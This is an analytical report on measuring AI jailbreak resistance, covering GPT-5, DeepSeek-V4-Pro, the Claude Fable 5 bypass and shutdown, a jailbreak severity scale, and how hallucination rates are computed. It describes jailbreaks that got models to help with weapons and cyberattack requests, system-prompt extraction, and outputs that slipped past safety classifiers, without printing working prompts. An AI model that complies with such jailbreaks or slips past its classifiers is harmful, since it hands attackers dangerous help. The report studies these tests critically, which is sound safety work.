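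Security Buzz's news article *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* made the result sound worse by giving GPT-5 an "89% jailbreak success rate" without a system prompt. That figure isn't in SPLX's report. It appears to be 100 minus the overall score of 11. That calculation would count a failure to stay loyal to an unnamed company as a jailbreak.

### How repeated attempts add up

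A model that resists almost every attack can still fail quickly if people keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe output in 0.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests on non-violent crime. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and about 92% in 500. The faster model failed 6.6% of the time in the same category, so an attacker would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A bypass on the first day is therefore consistent with the system card's figures.

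The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are rarely independent. A 0.5% failure rate could mean that every prompt has a small chance of working, or that one prompt in 200 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt would be useless, but anyone who found a working prompt could reuse it and pass it on.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an average rate can hide this difference. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. Repeating a prompt gains nothing when there is no randomness, because it either always works or never does, but with more randomness a later attempt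 may succeed where the first failed.

Results from a public contest in November 2026 also suggest that attempts are far from independent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who tried 200 times would have succeeded at least once. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill and the reuse of working methods probably account for much of the difference.

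### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

One successful conversation shows that a bypass exists, but measuring how reliably it works requires trying it on many different requests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro this way for FAR.AI and published their results in *Security Stress Test* 17 days after the model's release. Their requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

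The model refused every direct request, but when the researchers used three kinds of attack, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The attacks took a person between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. One had already worked on DeepSeek's previous model and needed no changes, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a known weakness.

In their published summary, Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or say who or what graded the answers. Two of the attacks had an overall success rate of 99.6%. If that is a simple percentage of all requests, there were at least 223. Grading errors could shift the rate by a few points, but they are very unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to nearly 100%.

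DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 covers the model's design, licence, intended uses and training data, but contains no safety test or risk assessment. It makes no claim about jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's result does not contradict it. FAR.AI's test provided information about the strength of V4's safeguards that the card lacked.

FAR.AI's figures apply only to the April version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. NVIDIA lists a newer version, released on 13 August 2026. Because V4-Pro is an open-weight model, people who downloaded the April version can keep using it whatever DeepSeek fixes later. The developer of a closed model such as GPT-5 can block a bypass for everyone after learning of it.

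### What a tester can conclude from finding nothing

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how high the success rate could still be after a tester has made n attempts and failed every time. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of n failures in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a thousand attempts all fail, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

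Even at a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 29,000 attempts without a success to be confident that this chance was below 5%.

A deeper problem is that the rule applies only to attempts like those in the test, and more testing of the same kind cannot solve this. FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how wrong the rule can be for other kinds of attempts. If the model refused all 223 direct requests, the rule would put the success rate for direct requests below about 1.3%. That may well be right, but the rate was close to 100% once the researchers changed their approach. Attackers who adapt learn from each refusal and try methods the tester did not, so a bound calculated from the tester's attempts does not apply to theirs.

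FAR.AI ran into this limit in its own larger study, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), which compared four leading models under the same automated attacks. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts and looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

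FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain, for Grok 4.5 at a cost of $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, although outsiders had reported a bypass of Fable 5 the month before. FAR.AI estimated that finding one by its method would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 estimate depends on the attacker using FAR.AI's tools and not learning from the results. FAR.AI says that skilled attackers who adapt could probably find far more, and that for some models such expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. It calls its result "not a certificate of safety". The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because all four faced the same attacks.

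### Tests of models released in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Gray Swan tested it with attacks in single messages and in longer conversations, and estimated that one attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with a chemical weapon and a 2.9% chance of getting help with a biological one. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Whitehead (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that open-weight models had done worst on the new tracker.

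If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on a biological request after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Both numbers are small for a determined attacker. However, one successful request provides far less than the repeated, tailored help that OpenAI thinks a person would need to build a biological weapon. Gray Swan, which published these results itself, has also worked with OpenAI as an outside tester.

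SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, which let SecureBio make comparisons that ordinary customers can't. One early version had no safety classifiers, the separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. It rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all.

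Every version with the full set of safeguards refused these requests throughout the testing. A customer who tested only the finished product would have seen no problem, even while the model's own training was contributing little to the refusals. An attacker who got past the classifiers would then have faced a model that seldom refused. An outsider who reports a clean result after launch can't tell how many layers of defence produced it.

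### What a demonstration proves

A screenshot of a forbidden answer shows that the safeguards failed once. The failure matters more if the answer was accurate, could help someone do serious harm, and was hard to find elsewhere.

The NeuralTrust and Tenable demonstrations are weak by this standard. Both involved instructions for Molotov cocktails, which people have made for most of a century. SC Media does not mention any expert checking the instructions, and even correct ones would give an attacker little that a search engine would not.

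The two bypasses are weak evidence against OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, because they did not test its strongest safeguards, which OpenAI had added for biological and chemical weapons. They suggest a weakness in the model's ordinary training, since a method that works for a harmless or well-known recipe may also work for something worse. To find out, a tester would have to try the method on more dangerous requests, ask a specialist to check the answers, and share the details privately with the developer.

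FAR.AI's DeepSeek test provides better evidence that the answers were useful. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack. That rules out one common reason for useless answers, that the attack itself impairs the model, but it does not show that any particular forbidden answer was correct.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Alexandra Souly and colleagues, 2024), the paper OpenAI cites for the benchmark behind its jailbreak test, found that common grading methods rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges did. A model could stop refusing and still give an answer too vague or wrong to be useful. Some attacks that got past refusals also made models less capable.

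OpenAI's test for GPT-5 checked whether an answer broke the company's policies. This is a reasonable test of compliance, but it doesn't measure how much an answer would help an attacker. A policy grader may fail an answer that is useless to an attacker and pass one that looks harmless but contains one valuable detail.

Repeated attempts make overcounting much worse. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and a tester counts a request as broken if any of 50 answers is flagged. If the grader's mistakes are independent, the tester will report success on 92% of requests even when the model never gives a harmful answer. A tester can reduce the problem by using one grader to choose the most promising answer and another, ideally a person, to judge it. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this method with using a single grader for both steps.

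### Comparing success rates from different studies

An attack success rate depends on the model, but also on the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they accurately measure the same sort of thing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The trial would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part. Jailbreak studies often do something similar by comparing the success of one attempt with the best result from many.

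Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro vary widely because testers used different requests and attacks. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, used existing public tests, while FAR.AI chose its own requests about severe harms and its own attacks. Ubicloud gave the model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, but FAR.AI's attacks nearly always worked. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, Ubicloud gave the model a lower score, 84.42, and FAR.AI found that it refused every request.

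The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of model. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, while one type of attack succeeded 86.0%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 96%. A developer could therefore report a large improvement over an earlier model by testing the new one against weaker attacks, even without meaning to mislead.

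OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of fixed jailbreaks separately from tests of attacks over several messages. This lets outsiders compare a conversation like Tenable's with the relevant results, which was harder to do for GPT-5.

Safeguards can also refuse too much. A model that refused every request would have a perfect record against jailbreaks but would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that also credits models for answering harmless requests. The index gives more weight to refusals because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

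Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. It does this to imitate what a motivated attacker could do, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. But a closed model's lead may come partly from the classifiers around it, so readers can't tell from the index which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

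## The Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. It was the first time the government had limited the release of a leading AI model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra safety classifier. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Details that have emerged since mostly support Anthropic, but nobody has published the test that would settle the disagreement.

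### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic considered the hacking skills of the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release without safeguards. In one system card test, Anthropic asked models to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its classifiers, which pass requests about computer security to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did, but this is true only when the classifiers catch the request.

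The best-known claim in Anthropic's launch post was that a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws, "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic used "universal jailbreak" to mean any prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

The launch post did not mention that participants spent most of those hours attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. According to the system card, the public competition on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that participants could not automate their attacks heavily, because they had no API access, and could not go back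 a step after a block.

Other invited testers had got further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the final launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours it developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but not to complete long tasks reliably. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, used Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

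Anthropic concluded in the card that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but thought they would "hold up for several days" under continuous attack by leading red-teamers. It also reported that an unnamed partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks with harmful single-message requests about hacking, and that Fable 5 had complied with none.

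### The first public claims of a bypass

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator said on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt.

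Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information from public sources. According to Anthropic, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but the classifiers that guard against the worst harms run separately and were still working. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to obtain truly dangerous content.

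Outsiders can't check most of this, because only Anthropic has the logs that show which model wrote each answer. Its argument about public information is plausible, since it's hard to tell from screenshots of alarming topics whether the answers would help an attacker. But Anthropic defined jailbreaks narrowly when it said a real one must give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its launch post, it had also used "jailbreak" for minor techniques that work only in very limited contexts, and Pliny may well have found one of those.

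The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but he did not assess what the bypass had produced.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from the catalogue of 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The counts for the two previous models were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. This is a large improvement, reported by a company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, since 0DIN sells a scanner for them. However, Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or say what harmful behaviour the 11 jailbreaks unblocked. He says that 0DIN runs every new model through the entire catalogue, but also that the shutdown cut its testing short, so the three counts may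 not be fully comparable.

Hall blames the shutdown on Pliny's post. Other accounts, including Anthropic's, trace it to Amazon.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested, and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers stress-testing Fable 5 in launch week found a way to get information from it that could be useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told him the same day.

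It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials to raise concerns on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

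The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

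The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. The letter barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

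The government's severe response is poor evidence that the bypass was severe. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's technique. That would have been a much stronger reason to act, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

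Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), appeared that evening. It described a demonstration in which the technique had revealed "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but did not mention any code for exploiting them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

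### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique had reached only the "safety margin" around the behaviour Anthropic was trying to prevent. A classifier that blocked only the requests that looked clearly harmful would miss some harmful ones, so Anthropic sets it to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

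The margin also helps against jailbreaks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and seriously harmful requests score at least 70. Anthropic could block only requests above 70, but it blocks everything above 40. If someone finds a way of prompting that lowers any request's score by 20 points, a request that would have scored 50 now scores 30 and gets through. Seriously harmful requests still score at least 50, so the classifier still blocks them.

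Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It ranks narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock one specific kind of dangerous behaviour, as more serious, and universal jailbreaks as the most serious. On 30 June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor.

This account fits the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found better than it fits the exploit code. Shortly after the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic classified finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and says this category overlaps considerably with the safety margin. But it classified exploit development as high-risk, and intended to block it whether or not other models could do it. By that list, the exploit code went beyond the margin, even if it was of little use to an attacker.

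The exploit code could also have an innocent purpose. Programmers who have fixed a flaw often write a small program that triggers it, to check that the fix works. The same program could be the start of an attack. Classifiers have to separate the two uses without information about who is asking, so some disagreement over where to draw the line is inevitable.

Judging by the published descriptions, AISI's pre-launch result looks more serious than anything in Amazon's report. AISI's testers got answers about exploiting software and sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. The system card included this result on the day of release, but Anthropic does not explain how it would classify AISI's jailbreak.

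### Who checked what

Amazon's report does not appear to be public, so outsiders depend on accounts from people who have seen it. Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

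If that is right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic did not publish the prompts or say how many attempts each model needed, and a model that succeeds once in 50 tries is less useful than one that succeeds every time. But Amazon and the government both had the report, so they could easily test the claim that weaker models could do the same.

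The larger problem is that Anthropic compared the outputs in the report, which don't show the most that the technique could have produced. On easy problems, a weak model can match the results of a bypass even if the bypass has unlocked the full strength of a much better model. A more informative test would use problems that usually only a Mythos-class model can solve, such as those in the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. A success rate near 9% with the technique would suggest that it unlocked little of the extra capability, and a rate near 88% would suggest that it unlocked nearly all of it. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but it has published no test of this kind.

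Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, is the main independent source. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This code is suitable for testing whether the safeguards respond, but it provides little evidence of whether the model would find serious, unknown flaws in real software.

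Moussouris doesn't think the researchers bypassed anything. She thinks they made the kind of request defenders make every day and got the help the model should give. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy to use but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. In an extract from The Atlantic posted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and nobody with the opposite view has published a reading of the report.

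Her argument is stronger on what the safeguards should block than on whether they failed. By her own account, the model first refused to help, and the researchers then got the help another way. If Anthropic meant to block that help, the researchers bypassed the safeguards, though perhaps harmlessly.

BitsMinds reports that 76 other security professionals opposed the shutdown and signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls, including Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model. But Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter doesn't help establish what the bypass could do.

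### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic spent the second half of June working with the government and Amazon on a fix. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, with a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

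According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tested. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for someone who kept trying. The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker who knew of the fix would try a variation.

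Anthropic adds that CAISI, the US government's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's researchers did say this about the old safeguards, that is striking, because another part of the same department had just restricted the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and Anthropic gives no figures or description of the tests.

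Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how many more. At launch, it reported that all the safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions, though the rate could have been much higher for people who work in security.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the fix hinders defenders more than attackers, as she had warned it would. Attackers can use foreign and open-weight models with fewer restrictions, while the fix sends defenders who use Fable 5 to a weaker model in the middle of their work. She gives no measured rate of false alarms either, so it is unclear how much work the fix disrupts. She seems right that defenders are hindered more, at least for flaws that other models can find just as easily.

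Anthropic later moved some way towards her position. It says in its card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, that the new safeguards will allow vulnerability discovery. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept some of the behaviour that had contributed to a worldwide shutdown in June, even in a more capable model.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, neither side could cite an agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before a developer should withdraw a model. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate the severity of flaws in programs. With help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a similar system for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores them on four axes.

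| Axis | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Success on the first or second try, with little skill |
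| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the risk, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

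Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored as severe because it would have given attackers something new. The same output today would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

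This is a sensible way to measure how much difference a single jailbreak makes, but it is less good at measuring the total risk from all models. If five companies release models that leak the same dangerous capability, each can point to the other four and score its own leak as zero. A developer's safeguards would then look better as its competitors' got worse. An additional score for what an attacker could do with all available models would address this, although it would be hard to say which developer should act on it.

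A more obvious objection is that Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing a model to a dispute over severity, and that the scale supports its side. On Anthropic's test results, the Amazon technique would have a capability gain of zero and would therefore be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to use or discover. That rating would depend entirely on one measurement, made by Anthropic itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are not neutral either, since all three sell AI models and would prefer a standard that rarely requires anyone to withdraw one.

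That doesn't make the scale wrong. Anthropic had to explain its reasoning in enough detail for others to criticize it, which the government did not do in its letter. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Reviewers can raise a score but not lower it, which limits one way of abusing the scale. The scale's weakness is that developers grade their own failures. A body such as CAISI or AISI could measure the capability gain instead, using hard problems as well as those in the original report. Developers would still have a say in the rules.

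### After the relaunch

Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) describes a thread on X in which the researcher Vitto Rivabella reported another jailbreak two days after the model's return. It took a long series of messages and produced some problematic content, including disinformation. Red Hot Cyber calls the jailbreak partially successful and describes the model as still hard to jailbreak consistently. Even if the account is accurate, the jailbreak was not universal and has little bearing on the cybersecurity safeguards.

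Unconfirmed rumours also circulated in July of a universal technique that its finder was withholding, and of a second shutdown on 2 July. Outsiders could not test a technique they had not seen, and Anthropic said only that access returned on 1 July in its relaunch announcement. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks privately. Anthropic could confirm a secret technique from a submission there, but the public would have to rely on Anthropic to report it.

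The best outside evidence on universal jailbreaks from that month is still FAR.AI's automated search, which found none for Fable 5.

### How the launch claims held up

None of the published evidence flatly contradicts a factual claim in Anthropic's card. The closest case is Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand top experts for several days. Amazon's researchers got past them within about two days of the launch, and AISI had needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions. Anthropic did not define "withstand", so it is unclear whether this counts as a failure. If it meant that nobody would get any forbidden answers, AISI's result on the next page of the card had already disproved it, but if it meant that nobody would find a universal jailbreak, the expectation was met as far as anyone has shown.

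The statement that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult" may be true of a universal jailbreak, but Amazon's result shows that getting some blocked help was easy. 0DIN's 11 working jailbreaks likewise qualify the finding that 30 public ones had all failed. Both results can be correct because the jailbreaks and requests were different, but the 30 failures don't show that Fable 5 was immune to known techniques.

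The bypass did not disprove the claim that the bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, although that claim was weaker than it sounded because most of the testing was on Opus 4.8. It also did not disprove the claim that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8, and 0DIN's counts also support the claim.

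Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 is still unresolved. Amazon's report does not contradict the claim, because Opus 4.8 could apparently do everything the report describes. But the classifiers almost always fired in the tests Anthropic based the claim on, so those tests show little about what the model could do when they didn't fire, which was the question after 11 June.

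## Hallucination rates measured by outsiders

A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%. Both figures could be right, because the tests used different questions and probably divided by different totals. To interpret a hallucination rate, readers need to know what the model was asked, who or what graded its answers, and which total the tester divided by.

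### Conversations, memory questions and summaries

Developers often test factual accuracy on conversations like those their users have. For the Astra card, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged an error. It measured how often Astra's response contained any error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often Astra repeated the flagged error. The response-level rate is the more demanding measure because a model could avoid every flagged error and still make new ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. It does not explain in this part of the card how it graded the responses. For GPT-5, it used another model with web access.

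A tester can also count individual claims, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and a response makes 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The same model could therefore have a hallucination rate of 1% when measured by claim or 18% when measured by response.

In closed-book tests, by contrast, the model answers short factual questions from memory, without searching the web. PersonQA, an in-house OpenAI test, covers publicly available facts about people. o3 had a hallucination rate of about 33% on it, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. OpenAI's card for o3 gave the older o1 a rate of only 16%, but o3 also got more questions right, 59% against 47%. If these are all shares of the full set of questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of them and o3 to only 8%, so o3 guessed far more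 often.

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, tests whether models add information when they summarise a document. A grading model called HHEM checks each summary against the document, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain information the document does not. A summary can repeat the document's errors without penalty, but adding a true statement from elsewhere counts as a hallucination. The test is a poor measure of what a model knows, but it is useful to anyone who wants a reliable summary of a contract or a report.

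At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of about 1.4% on Vectara's test and 81% on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' closed-book test. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often GPT-5 misleads people in ordinary use.

### Three ways to divide the same answers

Even on a single closed-book test, the rate depends on what the tester does with abstentions, the answers in which a model says it does not know. Particle News' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* gives OpenAI's results for two models on one test. A GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, which leaves 22% right. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, which leaves 24% right. Those results produce three different hallucination rates for each model:

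| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 model | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions asked shows how often a user will get a false answer. Dividing it by the questions answered shows how far to trust the answers a model gives, and more than half of the GPT-5 model's answers were wrong. Dividing it by the questions the model did not get right shows how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, which o4-mini nearly always did.

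A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would have put o4-mini slightly ahead. OpenAI used results like these to argue that leaderboards should penalise confident errors and treat "I don't know" as neutral. Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to score answers in a similar way.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard. A typical question has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number.

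The model answers without tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

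Jackson and colleagues define the two main measures as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among all the answers that were not correct. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy and hallucination rate can work out how often it was wrong overall:

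wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

When Artificial Analysis repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, their indexes barely changed, so chance has little effect on the results. The test's design matters more. All the questions are in English, many draw on American or British sources, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write them could favour OpenAI's models. The grader also marks an answer as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know and then mentions two possible answers, even if one is right. A developer could lower its model's hallucination rate by training it to hedge in this way, without teaching it anything new.

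Hallucination rates in everyday use may also be higher or lower than on the test. Most people don't tell a chatbot that it is better to admit ignorance, so a model might guess more often for them. But many chatbots can search the web, which should help with the sort of obscure facts AA-Omniscience covers.

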